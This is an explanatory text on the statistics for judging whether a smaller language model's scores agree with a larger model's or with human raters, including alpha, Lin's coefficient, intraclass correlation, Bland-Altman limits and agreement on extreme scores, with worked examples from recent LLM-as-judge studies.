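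Studies of language models as scorers seldom report Lin's coefficient by name, but many report the same number as quadratically weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for this kappa in terms of means, variances and covariance, and it reduces to Lin's when the variances are computed by dividing by n.

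Alpha and Lin's coefficient use the same observed disagreement but calculate the disagreement expected by chance differently. Lin's coefficient in effect pairs a random rating from one scorer with a random rating from the other, whereas alpha draws both ratings from the two scorers' pooled ratings. Alpha therefore falls faster as the scorers' severity diverges. If Pearson's r is 1 and both scorers have the same standard deviation, a difference of one standard deviation between their means gives 0.67 for Lin's coefficient and 0.60 for alpha. A difference of two standard deviations gives 0.33 and 0.

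The *intraclass correlation* estimates how much of the variance in the ratings comes from real differences between the outputs. It has several versions, which can give very different results on the same data. In an invented example from Tinsley and Weiss, three judges rate ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. The second judge always rates two points higher than the first, and the third always rates two points higher than the second. The intraclass correlation is 1.00 if the calculation ignores the differences between the judges' average ratings and 0.18 if it counts them as error.

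Two versions of the intraclass correlation matter most for comparing scorers. The *consistency* version ignores a difference between the scorers' means, while the *absolute-agreement* version counts it as disagreement. Fang, Hutson and Yu (2025), in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, give the formula for absolute agreement, which for two scorers is almost the same as the formula for Lin's coefficient. They explain that Lin's coefficient applies to two fixed raters, while the intraclass correlation also covers raters drawn at random from a larger group. The table gives each coefficient for the ten outputs, first as rated and then with three points added to each of the smaller model's ratings.

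| Coefficient | As rated | Smaller model raised by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.634 | 0.388 |
| Lin's coefficient (quadratically weighted kappa) | 0.609 | 0.363 |
| Interval alpha | 0.629 | 0.242 |

Compression causes the drop from r to the consistency version, since those two are equal when the spreads are equal. Severity causes the drop from consistency to absolute agreement. (In the first column, absolute agreement is slightly higher than consistency because its formula subtracts the difference in means expected by chance, and here the means are identical.) Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both versions whenever consistency is clearly higher, because the gap is a sign of systematic bias.

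They also criticise the oldest version, the one-way intraclass correlation, as invalid and misleading when the raters have systematic biases, because its model has no term for them. The objection is relevant to alpha because, in large samples, interval alpha for two scorers equals the one-way version. In Tinsley and Weiss's example, their 0.18 is the one-way figure, alpha is 0.17, and the newer absolute-agreement version gives 0.36. Alpha does treat the scorers as interchangeable, but an evaluator who wants to replace one model with another needs to know whether they are, so a low alpha is relevant for that purpose. However, it is a poor estimate of the noise that would remain after correcting the bias.

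Software often prints a significance test beside an intraclass correlation. Evaluators can usually ignore it, because it tests whether agreement is above zero, which is rarely in doubt. The standard F test also assumes normally distributed ratings. When Fang and colleagues simulated uncorrelated ratings from a heavy-tailed distribution, the test was significant in about 20% of large samples instead of the intended 5%.

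For human raters, the choice of coefficient often makes no practical difference. In one of de Raadt and colleagues' examples, two observers rated the same teacher on 35 items, and r was 0.83, the consistency intraclass correlation 0.81 and quadratically weighted kappa 0.77. Across all their simulated and real data, the correlation coefficients nearly always led to the same conclusion about reliability, and weighted kappa usually did too, because the raters' means and spreads were similar. Trained people who share a scoring guide tend to be about equally strict, but language models given the same prompt can differ much more in strictness.

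### Five scorers with the same order and different scores

*Beyond Recall* compares language models as scorers and shows the gap between agreeing on order and agreeing on scores. The study tests whether a written profile of a person helps a model predict how that person would behave, using 14 people who published autobiographies. Each scorer compares a prediction with a passage from the autobiography that the predicting model has not seen, and rates the prediction from 1 ("refuses or off-base") to 5 ("predicts specific outcome"). The scoring prompt gives a short label for each score but no examples.

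The main panel consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Spearman's rho between pairs of these models ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, but ordinal alpha for all five was 0.659. Adding Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored responses about one point higher on average, lowered alpha to 0.535.

*Beyond Recall* attributes the fall to the extra point. That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant offset doesn't change rho, and the lowest rho between any two of the seven scorers was 0.29. The Gemini models must also have ordered some responses differently. The scorers also disagreed in the study's calibration test, where the three Claude models each gave a correct answer padded with generic text an average of 5.00, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 3.80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.20. So a scorer that was lenient on the real responses was extremely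 harsh on one kind of good answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also rated responses for only some of the authors, which makes its correlations less certain.

The study's main conclusions still held with both panels. Compared with giving the model nothing, giving it the profile raised the average score by 0.35 points with five scorers and by 0.45 with seven. No author's result changed direction. This supports the case for correlation when the question is whether the profile helps. But the size of the benefit depended on the panel, and was more than a quarter larger with seven scorers than with five.

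The study also relies on the absolute level of its scores. It treats a change that crosses a whole number, such as from 2.8 to 3.1, as stronger evidence than an equal change that doesn't, because the whole numbers have labels. If two scorers that are a point more lenient join a panel of five and rate every response, the panel's average rises by 2/7, or about 0.29 points. That would raise a score of 2.8 above 3 with no change in the response.

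### Twelve models mark the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the absolute view. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each marked 977 essays in Portuguese three times. Students wrote the essays as practice for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, and submitted them to essay-marking websites. The paper compares the models' marks with those from the websites, which it uses as the human scores. The rubric has five competencies, each worth up to 200 points in steps of 40, for a maximum of 1,000.

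All twelve models had nearly the same correlation with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differed widely in severity. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest averaged 189 below, a gap of 219 points. The table shows seven of the twelve models, with every figure measured against the human marks. The kappa is quadratically weighted and averaged across competencies.

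| Model | Average difference from human marks | Pearson's r | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same r, but their average marks are 149 points apart. An evaluator would pick Claude Opus 4.6 by r but one of the two Llama models by kappa. The differences in kappa are small, though. When Sunkavalli removed each model's average severity and ranked the models by kappa again, no change in the ranking was larger than chance could explain.

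The human marks are a weak standard because the websites do not say who gave them or how many people marked each essay. This limits what the correlations can show, but it does not affect the 219-point range between models. Every model marked the same essays, so the range would be the same if it were measured from the models' own average instead of the human marks.

The study also divides the variance of the models' marks into its sources. Differences between essays account for 60% of the variance and differences in severity between models for 17%. The rest is disagreement about particular essays or topics, and variation between repeated runs. For two models picked at random, these shares suggest an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.72 for consistency and 0.60 for absolute agreement. Absolute agreement would fall much further below consistency if the two were the most lenient and the strictest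 model. If both spread their marks about as widely as the average model and correlated about as well as the average pair, their alpha would be roughly 0.1.

When essays are judged against a pass mark, a scorer that is too severe fails some that should pass. With the pass mark at 600 points, 56% of all the essays in the test passed under the human marks but failed under Nova Lite, a cheap model, while 1% failed under the human marks but passed under Nova Lite. The correlation was poor (r = 0.47), but an evaluator could not have told from it that nearly all the errors would be in one direction.

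Sunkavalli repeated the test with better human marks, on a set of English essays that two trained people had each marked from 1 to 6. The pass mark was 4, and the second person's marks were the standard. Depending on the model, 11% to 86% of the essays passed by that standard but failed under the model, with a median of 66%. Under the first person's marks, the figure was 4%. Across the four sets of English essays in the study, the two trained people's averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the range between the models' averages was 15% to 33%. This is why de Raadt and colleagues' reassuring result for human raters does not carry over to models.

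Replacing a model with a newer version can cause the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks. If a school had switched versions between two years, its marks would have dropped sharply even if its students wrote just as well. The two versions' correlations with the human marks were similar, at 0.51 and 0.53.

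### If the offset is known, subtract it

A defender of correlation can answer that a difference in severity is the easiest error to correct. If a smaller model is known to score three points too high, the evaluator can subtract three. Tinsley and Weiss agree that differences between judges should not count as error when decisions rest on ratings already adjusted for them. The formula for alpha also supports this reply. In large samples, r is the highest alpha that any linear adjustment of one scorer's ratings can produce. Such an adjustment may therefore fix a low alpha when r is high, but it can't fix a low r.

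A constant offset can be subtracted, but someone must first decide which scorer's level is correct, and *Beyond Recall* left its scores unadjusted for this reason. The offset is also specific to a prompt and model version. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the models kept nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau 0.89), but with the English rubric the order changed considerably (0.56). A single offset may not be enough either, since on some sets of essays it varied with the quality of the writing. Subtracting an average offset removed many of Nova Lite's incorrect fail decisions but did not make its pass decisions dependable.

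Even where subtracting the offset would work, readers can do it only if the study reports the offset. Neither r nor rho contains it, so a paper that validates a smaller model with a correlation alone leaves it out. If the paper also reported the two scorers' means and standard deviations, readers could calculate the offset, alpha, Lin's coefficient and the likely effect on a pass mark.

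## The case against relying on any single coefficient

An interval alpha of 0.60 can result from different problems. The smaller model may be one standard deviation too lenient, which subtracting a constant would fix, or it may use only a third of the larger model's spread, which stretching the scale would fix. The two models may also have equal means and equal spreads but a Pearson's r of 0.60. Adjusting the scale can't fix that, because the models disagree about which outputs are better.

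On the third view of what a smaller scorer must show, this is a reason to report severity, compression, curvature and random disagreement separately instead of looking for the right coefficient, since each calls for a different remedy. Averaging several runs reduces the "random" disagreement that comes from a scorer's ratings changing between runs, but not the part that comes from it consistently rating a particular output differently from the other scorer. In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, disagreement between models about particular essays made up 14% of the variance, and variation between runs made up 8%.

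### Differences and slopes

The *mean signed difference* is the average of the smaller model's score minus the larger model's, and it measures severity. The *mean absolute difference* ignores the signs, so it measures how far apart the scores typically are. In the ten-output example, the absolute difference is 2.0, but the signed difference is 0 because the smaller model overscores the weak outputs and underscores the strong ones by the same total amount.

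*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the mean difference and the mean absolute difference alongside the correlations. Tiwari had two small models that run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rate 300 responses from 0 to 100, and compared their ratings with the average ratings of nine people. Pearson's r was 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. The differences separate the two models much better. LLaMA's ratings averaged 23.0 points above the people's and Qwen's averaged 9.5 above, with mean absolute differences of 27.7 and 18.6.

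Overscoring and underscoring add up in the mean absolute difference and cancel in the mean signed difference, so the size of each can be calculated from those two figures. LLaMA overscores by an average of about 25 points per response and underscores by about 2, while Qwen's averages are about 14 and 5. Subtracting a constant would therefore remove much of LLaMA's error, but its r would still be 0.28. Averaging more runs would barely help, because LLaMA gave the same score in all three runs for 97% of the responses. The two models' scores had an r of 0.53 with each other and a mean absolute difference of 16.9 points, and LLaMA's average was 13.5 points higher than Qwen's.

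To check for compression, the evaluator can fit a straight line that predicts the smaller model's scores from the larger's. In the ten-output example, the smaller model's score rises by 0.34 points for each point on the larger model's scale. A slope below 1 can also come from noise, because the slope equals r multiplied by the ratio of the smaller model's spread to the larger's. Two scorers with equal spreads and an r of 0.50 therefore give a slope of 0.50. Fitting the line in the other direction distinguishes the two cases. With equal spreads, the reverse slope is also 0.50, but in the ten-output example it is 2.79, so the smaller model does use a narrower range.

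Fitting a straight line also assumes that the relation is linear. A scorer might separate poor outputs from mediocre ones but give good and excellent outputs nearly the same rating. A single slope would then describe neither half of the scale. A rho well above r suggests this kind of curvature. In the ten-output example, rho and r are nearly equal.

The *cross-table* makes no such assumption. It counts how often each score from one model occurs with each score from the other.

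| Larger model's score | Smaller model: 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A reader can calculate every coefficient from this table and can also test thresholds that the evaluator never considered. For example, to catch the four outputs that the larger model rates 3 or lower, a threshold of 4 on the smaller model's scale would flag three of them, and a threshold of 5 would flag all four plus one false alarm. But a table for a ten-point scale has 100 cells, and a validation sample of 100 outputs leaves most of them empty or nearly so.

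### Bland and Altman's plot

Medical researchers have already debated whether correlation is enough to show agreement. For a long time, they used it to judge whether a new device, such as a cheap blood pressure monitor, could replace the established one. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, called that use of correlation misleading and proposed a graph and some simple arithmetic instead. The paper had more than 50,000 citations by May 2022, according to *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement*.

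For each output, the evaluator plots the difference between the two scores against their average. The *limits of agreement* are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed and do not depend on the level of the scores, about 95% of future differences should fall between the limits.

In the ten-output example, the differences (smaller minus larger) average 0 and their squares add up to 52. The standard deviation is therefore √(52/9) = 2.40, and the limits are 0 ± 4.7. An evaluator who could tolerate errors of only two points would reject the smaller model, even though r is 0.977.

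The plot is more informative than the limits here. The difference falls from +3 where the two scores average 2.5 to −3 where they average 8.5. A fitted line falls by 0.97 points for each one-point increase in the average, and the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.43 around it. Limits drawn around that line would be about ±0.8 instead of ±4.7. Flat limits are a poor summary when the difference depends on the level, and *Use of clinical tolerance limits* cautions against relying on them in that case. The table gives the same statistics for a smaller model that scores every output three points higher.

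| Statistic | As rated | Smaller model raised by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed difference | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Slope, smaller on larger | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Slope, larger on smaller | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Limits of agreement | −4.7 to +4.7 | −1.7 to +7.7 |

The horizontal axis needs to show the average of both scores. If the evaluator plots the difference against one scorer's ratings, noise alone produces a downward slope, because an output that this scorer happened to overrate tends to get a lower score from the other. Sunkavalli encountered this problem when sorting Portuguese essays by their human marks. The models scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower, which looks like severe compression. To find out how much of the pattern was real, Sunkavalli sorted the four sets of English essays by one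 trained marker's scores and measured the models against the other's. Compression remained in two sets, was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth.

### What each statistic guards against

Researchers who evaluate language models have started to make the same case as Bland and Altman. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenGER*, a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, that each of their statistics guards against a failure the others cannot detect. Correlations show whether the scorer preserves the ranking. The mean absolute difference reveals a scorer that is too strict by a constant amount. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the decision that matters most in German law exams, pass or fail. An intraclass correlation among the human reviewers shows how much agreement is reasonable to expect.

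Their main scorer is GPT-5.4-mini, a low-cost model that rates solutions from 0 to 100. On 30 solutions written by people, some with AI help, it had an r of 0.76 with the average of three human reviewers, a kappa of 0.60, a mean signed difference of −0.01 and a mean absolute difference of 10.8. Judged only by the signed difference, the scorer would look perfect. The absolute difference is less worrying than it looks, because the three reviewers' highest and lowest grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

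Nagl and colleagues also had five other models rescore solutions from twelve AI systems, so the cheap scorer, GPT-5.4-mini, can be compared directly with expensive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered the twelve systems much as GPT-5.4-mini did (rho 0.92), and its averages were about 10 points higher. The gap was 13 to 19 points for the five systems that GPT-5.4-mini ranked highest and between −2 and +4 for the three it ranked lowest, so it was not a constant offset. GPT-5.4-mini's averages were about two thirds as spread out as Gemini's.

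So subtracting a constant was the wrong remedy for Gemini, as the pass rates show. GPT-5.4-mini passed 62% of the solutions and Gemini passed 74%. When Nagl and colleagues subtracted Gemini's average offset relative to the human reviewers from its scores, its pass rate fell to 46%. Across the five scorers, the correction moved two closer to GPT-5.4-mini's 62% and three further away, although Nagl and colleagues write that it largely restores the pass rates.

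### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Reporting more statistics helps only if they measure different things. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed 24 papers that use or test language models as scorers. The papers generally used statistics suited to the type of score, but they handled ties, refusals and unusable answers in different ways and almost never explained the choice.

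Rao and Callison-Burch then prove that when both scorers only pass or fail each output, Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau (in the version that corrects for ties), the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal. This applies whenever an evaluator converts ratings into pass or fail verdicts. Rho is r computed on ranks, and with only two possible scores, replacing scores with ranks is a linear change that leaves r the same. A paper that reports three of these coefficients therefore gives no more evidence than a paper that reports one. With two scorers and a reasonably large sample, alpha also adds little to kappa unless the scorers' pass rates differ a great deal.

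Kappa adds some information to phi, because the two are equal when both scorers pass the same share of outputs and kappa is closer to zero when the shares differ. In one worked example, a person and a model judge 100 outputs. They agree on passing 40 and failing 30, the model alone passes 20, and the person alone passes 10. Phi is 0.408 and kappa is 0.400, a tiny gap even though the model passes 60 outputs and the person 50. Comparing the two coefficients is therefore not a sensitive way to detect a difference in pass rates.

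Neither coefficient shows the direction of the errors. If the model had passed 10 items that the person failed, and the person had passed 20 that the model failed, the model would be too strict instead of too lenient, but accuracy, phi and kappa would all be unchanged. The difference shows up only in the two-by-two table of verdicts, or in precision and recall.

Their checklist has eleven points, and most of them ask for information that the evaluator already has:

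- the type of score, the table of verdicts, and no more than one of the five identical coefficients
- how often a scorer declined to judge or gave an unusable answer, and what the evaluator did with those cases
- whether the coefficient pools all the criteria in a rubric or averages over them

The handling of refusals alone can change the result. In another worked example with 100 outputs, in which both raters could answer "cannot assess", kappa was 0.416 when those cases were dropped, 0.394 when they counted as fails and 0.370 when they formed a third category. Pooling criteria can change it far more. If kappa is 0.9 on a common, easy criterion and 0.2 on a rare, hard one, the average is 0.55, but Rao and Callison-Burch put the pooled kappa near 0.85.

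The proof does not extend to ratings on a longer scale, where r, rho and tau measure different things. An evaluator may have good reason to report more than one of them.

### Many-facet Rasch measurement

The statistics so far compare two columns of scores. *Many-facet Rasch measurement*, which comes from educational testing, instead tries to explain every rating at once. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries that people and language models rated from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. The model concerns the choice between one score and the next:

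log [ P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the scorer, δ the difficulty of getting high scores on that dimension, and τ the height of the step from c to c + 1. If a summary has quality 1.5, the step from 3 to 4 has height 1, and δ is 0, a scorer with severity 0.5 is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4. For a scorer with severity 1.5, the right-hand side is −1, and the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall to 0.37.

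Software estimates all these quantities together by finding the values that best fit the observed ratings. Scorers need not rate the same outputs, as long as enough outputs have ratings from more than one scorer to link the scales. That helps with Tinsley and Weiss's case, in which different judges rate different subjects. Compression is harder to see because this version of the model gives every scorer the same steps. A scorer that avoids the ends of the scale fits the model badly, and the evaluator has to estimate its steps separately to find out why.

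Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give the clearest example of a faulty rating scale that an agreement coefficient does not detect. Nine language models answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment calls for violence, mostly on five-point scales. On a working scale, each step up to the next answer requires a more hateful comment than the step before. The steps were out of order for the questions on violence, dehumanisation and genocide, which happens when some middle answer is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. Yet the nine models agreed fairly well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.758. The remedy for such a scale is to merge some of the answers.

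The method also assumes that a scorer is equally severe on every question, and language models often aren't. Sachdeva and Boudol measured each model's severity on a scale fitted to human ratings and let it vary by question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. They acknowledge that the approach takes substantial extra work. For two scorers and one question, it adds little to a table of differences and a plot, but it is worth the work for several scorers and a rubric of many parts.

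### Finding the cause of a low alpha

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, shows how two coefficients together can narrow down a cause. Its usual scorer is the low-cost GPT-4o Mini. For each quality the benchmark measures, GPT-4o Mini rated 200 samples alongside Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3.

| Quality rated | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean pairwise rho |
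|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness, question answering | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Factual correctness, summaries | 0.547 | 0.536 |
| Topic match | 0.549 | 0.574 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.421 | 0.430 |

If the models differed only in severity, rho would be high and alpha low. The two are nearly equal here, so Dalerci and colleagues conclude that the models disagree about the samples themselves. This inference is sound, though limited. Two scorers with an r of 0.55, equal spreads and an offset of one standard deviation would have an alpha of about 0.24 by the formula for alpha, far lower than any in the table.

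Mistral-Large-3 still scored higher than GPT-4o Mini on faithfulness, averaging 0.898 against 0.823. This row also has the widest gap between alpha and rho, and an offset of about a third of a standard deviation between the two models' scores would be enough to produce a gap of that size. When alpha and rho are nearly equal, a large offset can't be the main cause of the disagreement, but there can still be a small one, which would matter to anyone using a fixed pass mark.

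Depending on the quality rated, scores varied two to four times as much between models as between repeated runs of GPT-4o Mini, so run-to-run noise was not the main cause either. When Dalerci and colleagues read the samples with the largest disagreements, they found that GPT-4o Mini called an answer unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link outright, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. Rescaling the scores cannot resolve this difference, so the evaluator has to decide which reading of "faithful" they want and write it into the prompt.

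### Too many statistics to choose from

An evaluator who computes a dozen statistics can nearly always find one that makes the results look good. For the ten-output example, a paper could truthfully report "r = 0.98, with no average bias" and leave out the compression. A single agreed coefficient at least prevents this selective reporting and lets readers compare studies.

It is best to choose the main statistic based on how the scores will be used, before anyone looks at the ratings. For published averages, the main statistic is the signed difference, and for a fixed threshold, it is the table of verdicts. For decisions about individual outputs, it is the limits of agreement, and *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement* likewise recommends setting the acceptable range in advance. The other statistics can then be used to explain a failure on the main one, but not to excuse it.

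Choosing a statistic is not enough if the choice of sample is left open. Nagl and colleagues use the *alt-test* as a main criterion. It compares the scorer with each human reviewer in turn and counts a success if the scorer is about as close to the other reviewers as that person is. The scorer passes if it succeeds against at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of five on solutions written by people, with or without AI help, and against none on solutions written by AI systems. The paper's abstract mentions the first result, but the second is the relevant one for the benchmark's main use, ranking AI systems. With only five reviewers, neither result is precise.

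Sunkavalli registered his hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data, and reported the predictions that failed along with those that held. However, when he predicted that the best model's error would be no larger than the difference between two trained markers, he did not specify how many of the four sets of English essays this had to hold for. It held for one. He disclosed both readings of the prediction and counted it as unsupported.

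## Why two scorers part on extreme scores

Here, a score is extreme if it is 1, 2, 9 or 10 on the ten-point scale. In the ten-output example, the larger model gives six extreme scores and the smaller model gives none. They therefore never agree on an extreme score, even though r is 0.977.

Those six outputs largely determine the coefficients. They supply 37.5 of the 40.5 in the numerator of r, or 93%. Each output adds the product of its two scores' distances from their models' means, so the first output adds 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 and the fifth adds only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A 4 from the smaller model adds to the numerator because it is below that model's mean, however far it is from the larger model's 1. The six outputs also supply 44 of the 52 in squared disagreement behind interval alpha, or 85%. With ordinal distance, the share is 66%.

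Without these outputs, interval alpha falls from 0.629 to 0.50 and r falls from 0.977 to 0.83. On the four that remain, the larger model gives 3, 5, 6 and 8 and the smaller model gives 5, 5, 6 and 6. The observed disagreement drops from 5.2 to 2.0, but the expected disagreement drops proportionally more, from 14.0 to 4.0, because the remaining scores are closer together.

Both coefficients therefore depend on how many extreme outputs the validation sample contains. When ratings are normally distributed, the top and bottom tenths of one scorer's ratings together account for 65% of the covariance. Dangerous replies are rare, so an evaluator has good reason to add some to the sample, but this usually makes r higher than it would be for ordinary outputs.

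### Wrong level or wrong order

The two models pick the same three best outputs and the same three worst. A person reviewing the three outputs that the smaller model rated lowest would therefore see the right ones, but a fixed threshold, such as the alarm set at 3, would miss them. The smaller model's error here is in the level of its scores, which rescaling might correct.

Two scorers can also disagree about which outputs are the most extreme, even when their scores are highly correlated. Changing the scale can't fix this, because the scorers rank the outputs differently. For normally distributed scores, the table gives the probability that an output near the top of one scorer's list is equally near the top of the other's.

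| Correlation | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The overlap shrinks because the smaller model tends to rate the larger model's top outputs closer to its own mean. If both models' ratings are measured in standard deviations from their means and the correlation is 0.9, the smaller model's rating of an output averages 0.9 times the larger model's. Outputs in the larger model's top 10% average 1.75 on its scale and 1.58 on the smaller model's, well above the smaller model's top-10% cutoff of 1.28. For the top 1%, the averages are 2.67 and 2.40, just above the cutoff of 2.33. For the top 0.1%, they are 3.37 and 3.03, so the smaller model's average falls below its cutoff of 3.09. Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that for normally distributed scores with any correlation below 1, the probability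 that an output in one scorer's top group is also in the other's tends to zero as the groups narrow.

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 replies and wants to find the 100 that the larger model would rate most harmful. At a correlation of 0.9, the smaller model's top 100 would contain about 54 of them, and its top 600 would contain about 95. The smaller model can therefore still work as a first filter if the larger model or a person can check 600 replies instead of 100.

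Real ratings are not normally distributed, so they can agree better or worse at the extremes than the table suggests. For example, every model may give the top score to a blatantly harmful reply. The evaluator can measure agreement at the extremes with two counts. The first is how many of the larger model's extreme outputs also get an extreme score from the smaller model, which is 0 of 6 in the ten-output example. The second is how many of them are among the same number of highest-rated and lowest-rated outputs from the smaller model, which is 6 of 6. If only the first count is low, the smaller model ranks these outputs much as the larger one does but gives them less extreme scores. If both are low, it also ranks them differently.

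Both counts need enough extreme outputs. A random sample needs about 3,000 outputs to include 30 from the larger model's top 1%. Choosing the sample by the smaller model's scores would require fewer outputs, but it would leave out the extreme outputs that the smaller model missed.

### Habitual scores

One cause of compression is that many models favour one score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' ratings with human ratings of the same responses, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o favoured 4, and Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) gave 4 more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5. When the favoured score is at one end of the scale, the model gives too many extreme scores at that end.

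These tendencies mostly persisted when the prompt changed. When Li and colleagues listed the score descriptions in a different order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, the distribution of scores stayed much the same for every model except Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the five. Adding a scored example had a larger effect. If the prompt contained a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models tended to give that same score to the response they were rating.

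*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Gemma 3 12B scored traits such as grammar and organisation from 0 to 6, and most of its scores fell near the middle, while the human scores covered the whole range. The paper's own team gave the human trait scores, and other markers might have spread theirs less.

### Averaging over a model's score probabilities

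Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Some evaluators average the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities, which gives finer scores and fewer ties than taking the most likely score. But the average reaches either end of the scale only when the model is certain. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 5, a model assigns a probability of 60% to 5, 25% to 4 and 15% to 3. The most likely score is 5, but the average is 4.45, which rounds to 4. Any doubt about a 5 lowers the average, because the scale has no higher score to offset the lower ones. Averaging repeated runs has the same effect, since the average is 5 only if every run gives a 5.

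In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested three "decision models", which return a score and its probabilities instead of writing text. The models' scores closely match such averages. One model, Jev, rated how funny 1,500 edited news headlines were on a four-level scale. It placed 59% of the headlines in the middle fifth of the scale, compared with 20% for the average ratings of five people. For each one-point rise in the human average, Jev's score rose by only 0.202 points.

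That slope exaggerates the compression, because a weak correlation also lowers the slope. Jev's scores were 0.576 times as spread out as the human averages. Dividing the slope by that ratio gives a correlation of about 0.35, so the weak correlation lowered the slope more than the compression did.

The table gives the slope for each model and task, with the ratio of the model's spread to the human spread in brackets.

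| Scorer | Humour | Helpfulness | Relevance of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.20 (0.58) | 0.46 (0.98) | 0.42 (1.10) |
| Clef Flash | 0.48 (0.89) | 0.20 (0.70) | 0.26 (0.70) |
| Perplexity Decider | 0.26 (0.68) | 0.56 (0.94) | 0.22 (0.62) |

Jev's relevance scores were slightly more spread out than people's, so they were not compressed, but the slope was still only 0.42. Averaging over probabilities can't fully explain compression, because Jev's scores were averages on all three tasks, including relevance. Averaging narrows the range only where a model is unsure, and Jev may have been less sure about humour. The human reference scores were also averages, which would have removed some of their extremes.

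### When the prompt lowers the top scores

The wording of the top label may also matter. The highest label on the humour scale was "Funny". When Agrawal and Mamidi changed it to "Very funny" on a three-level scale and "Extremely funny" on a seven-level one, all three models gave lower scores, by about 3% to 8% of the scale. They still ranked the headlines almost as before, with a rho of at least 0.96 between old and new scores. On the other two tasks the top label stayed the same, and changing the number of levels usually raised the scores. This suggests that the new labels lowered the humour scores, although the experiment didn't change the label alone.

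A literal reading of the instructions may explain a larger disagreement. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. Each model's score was the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number. For fluency, the median of three experts' ratings was 5 on 86% of the summaries, so a scorer that always gave 5 would have matched it that often. Gemma matched the median on 13% of the summaries and Qwen on 25%, and most of the mismatched scores were too low.

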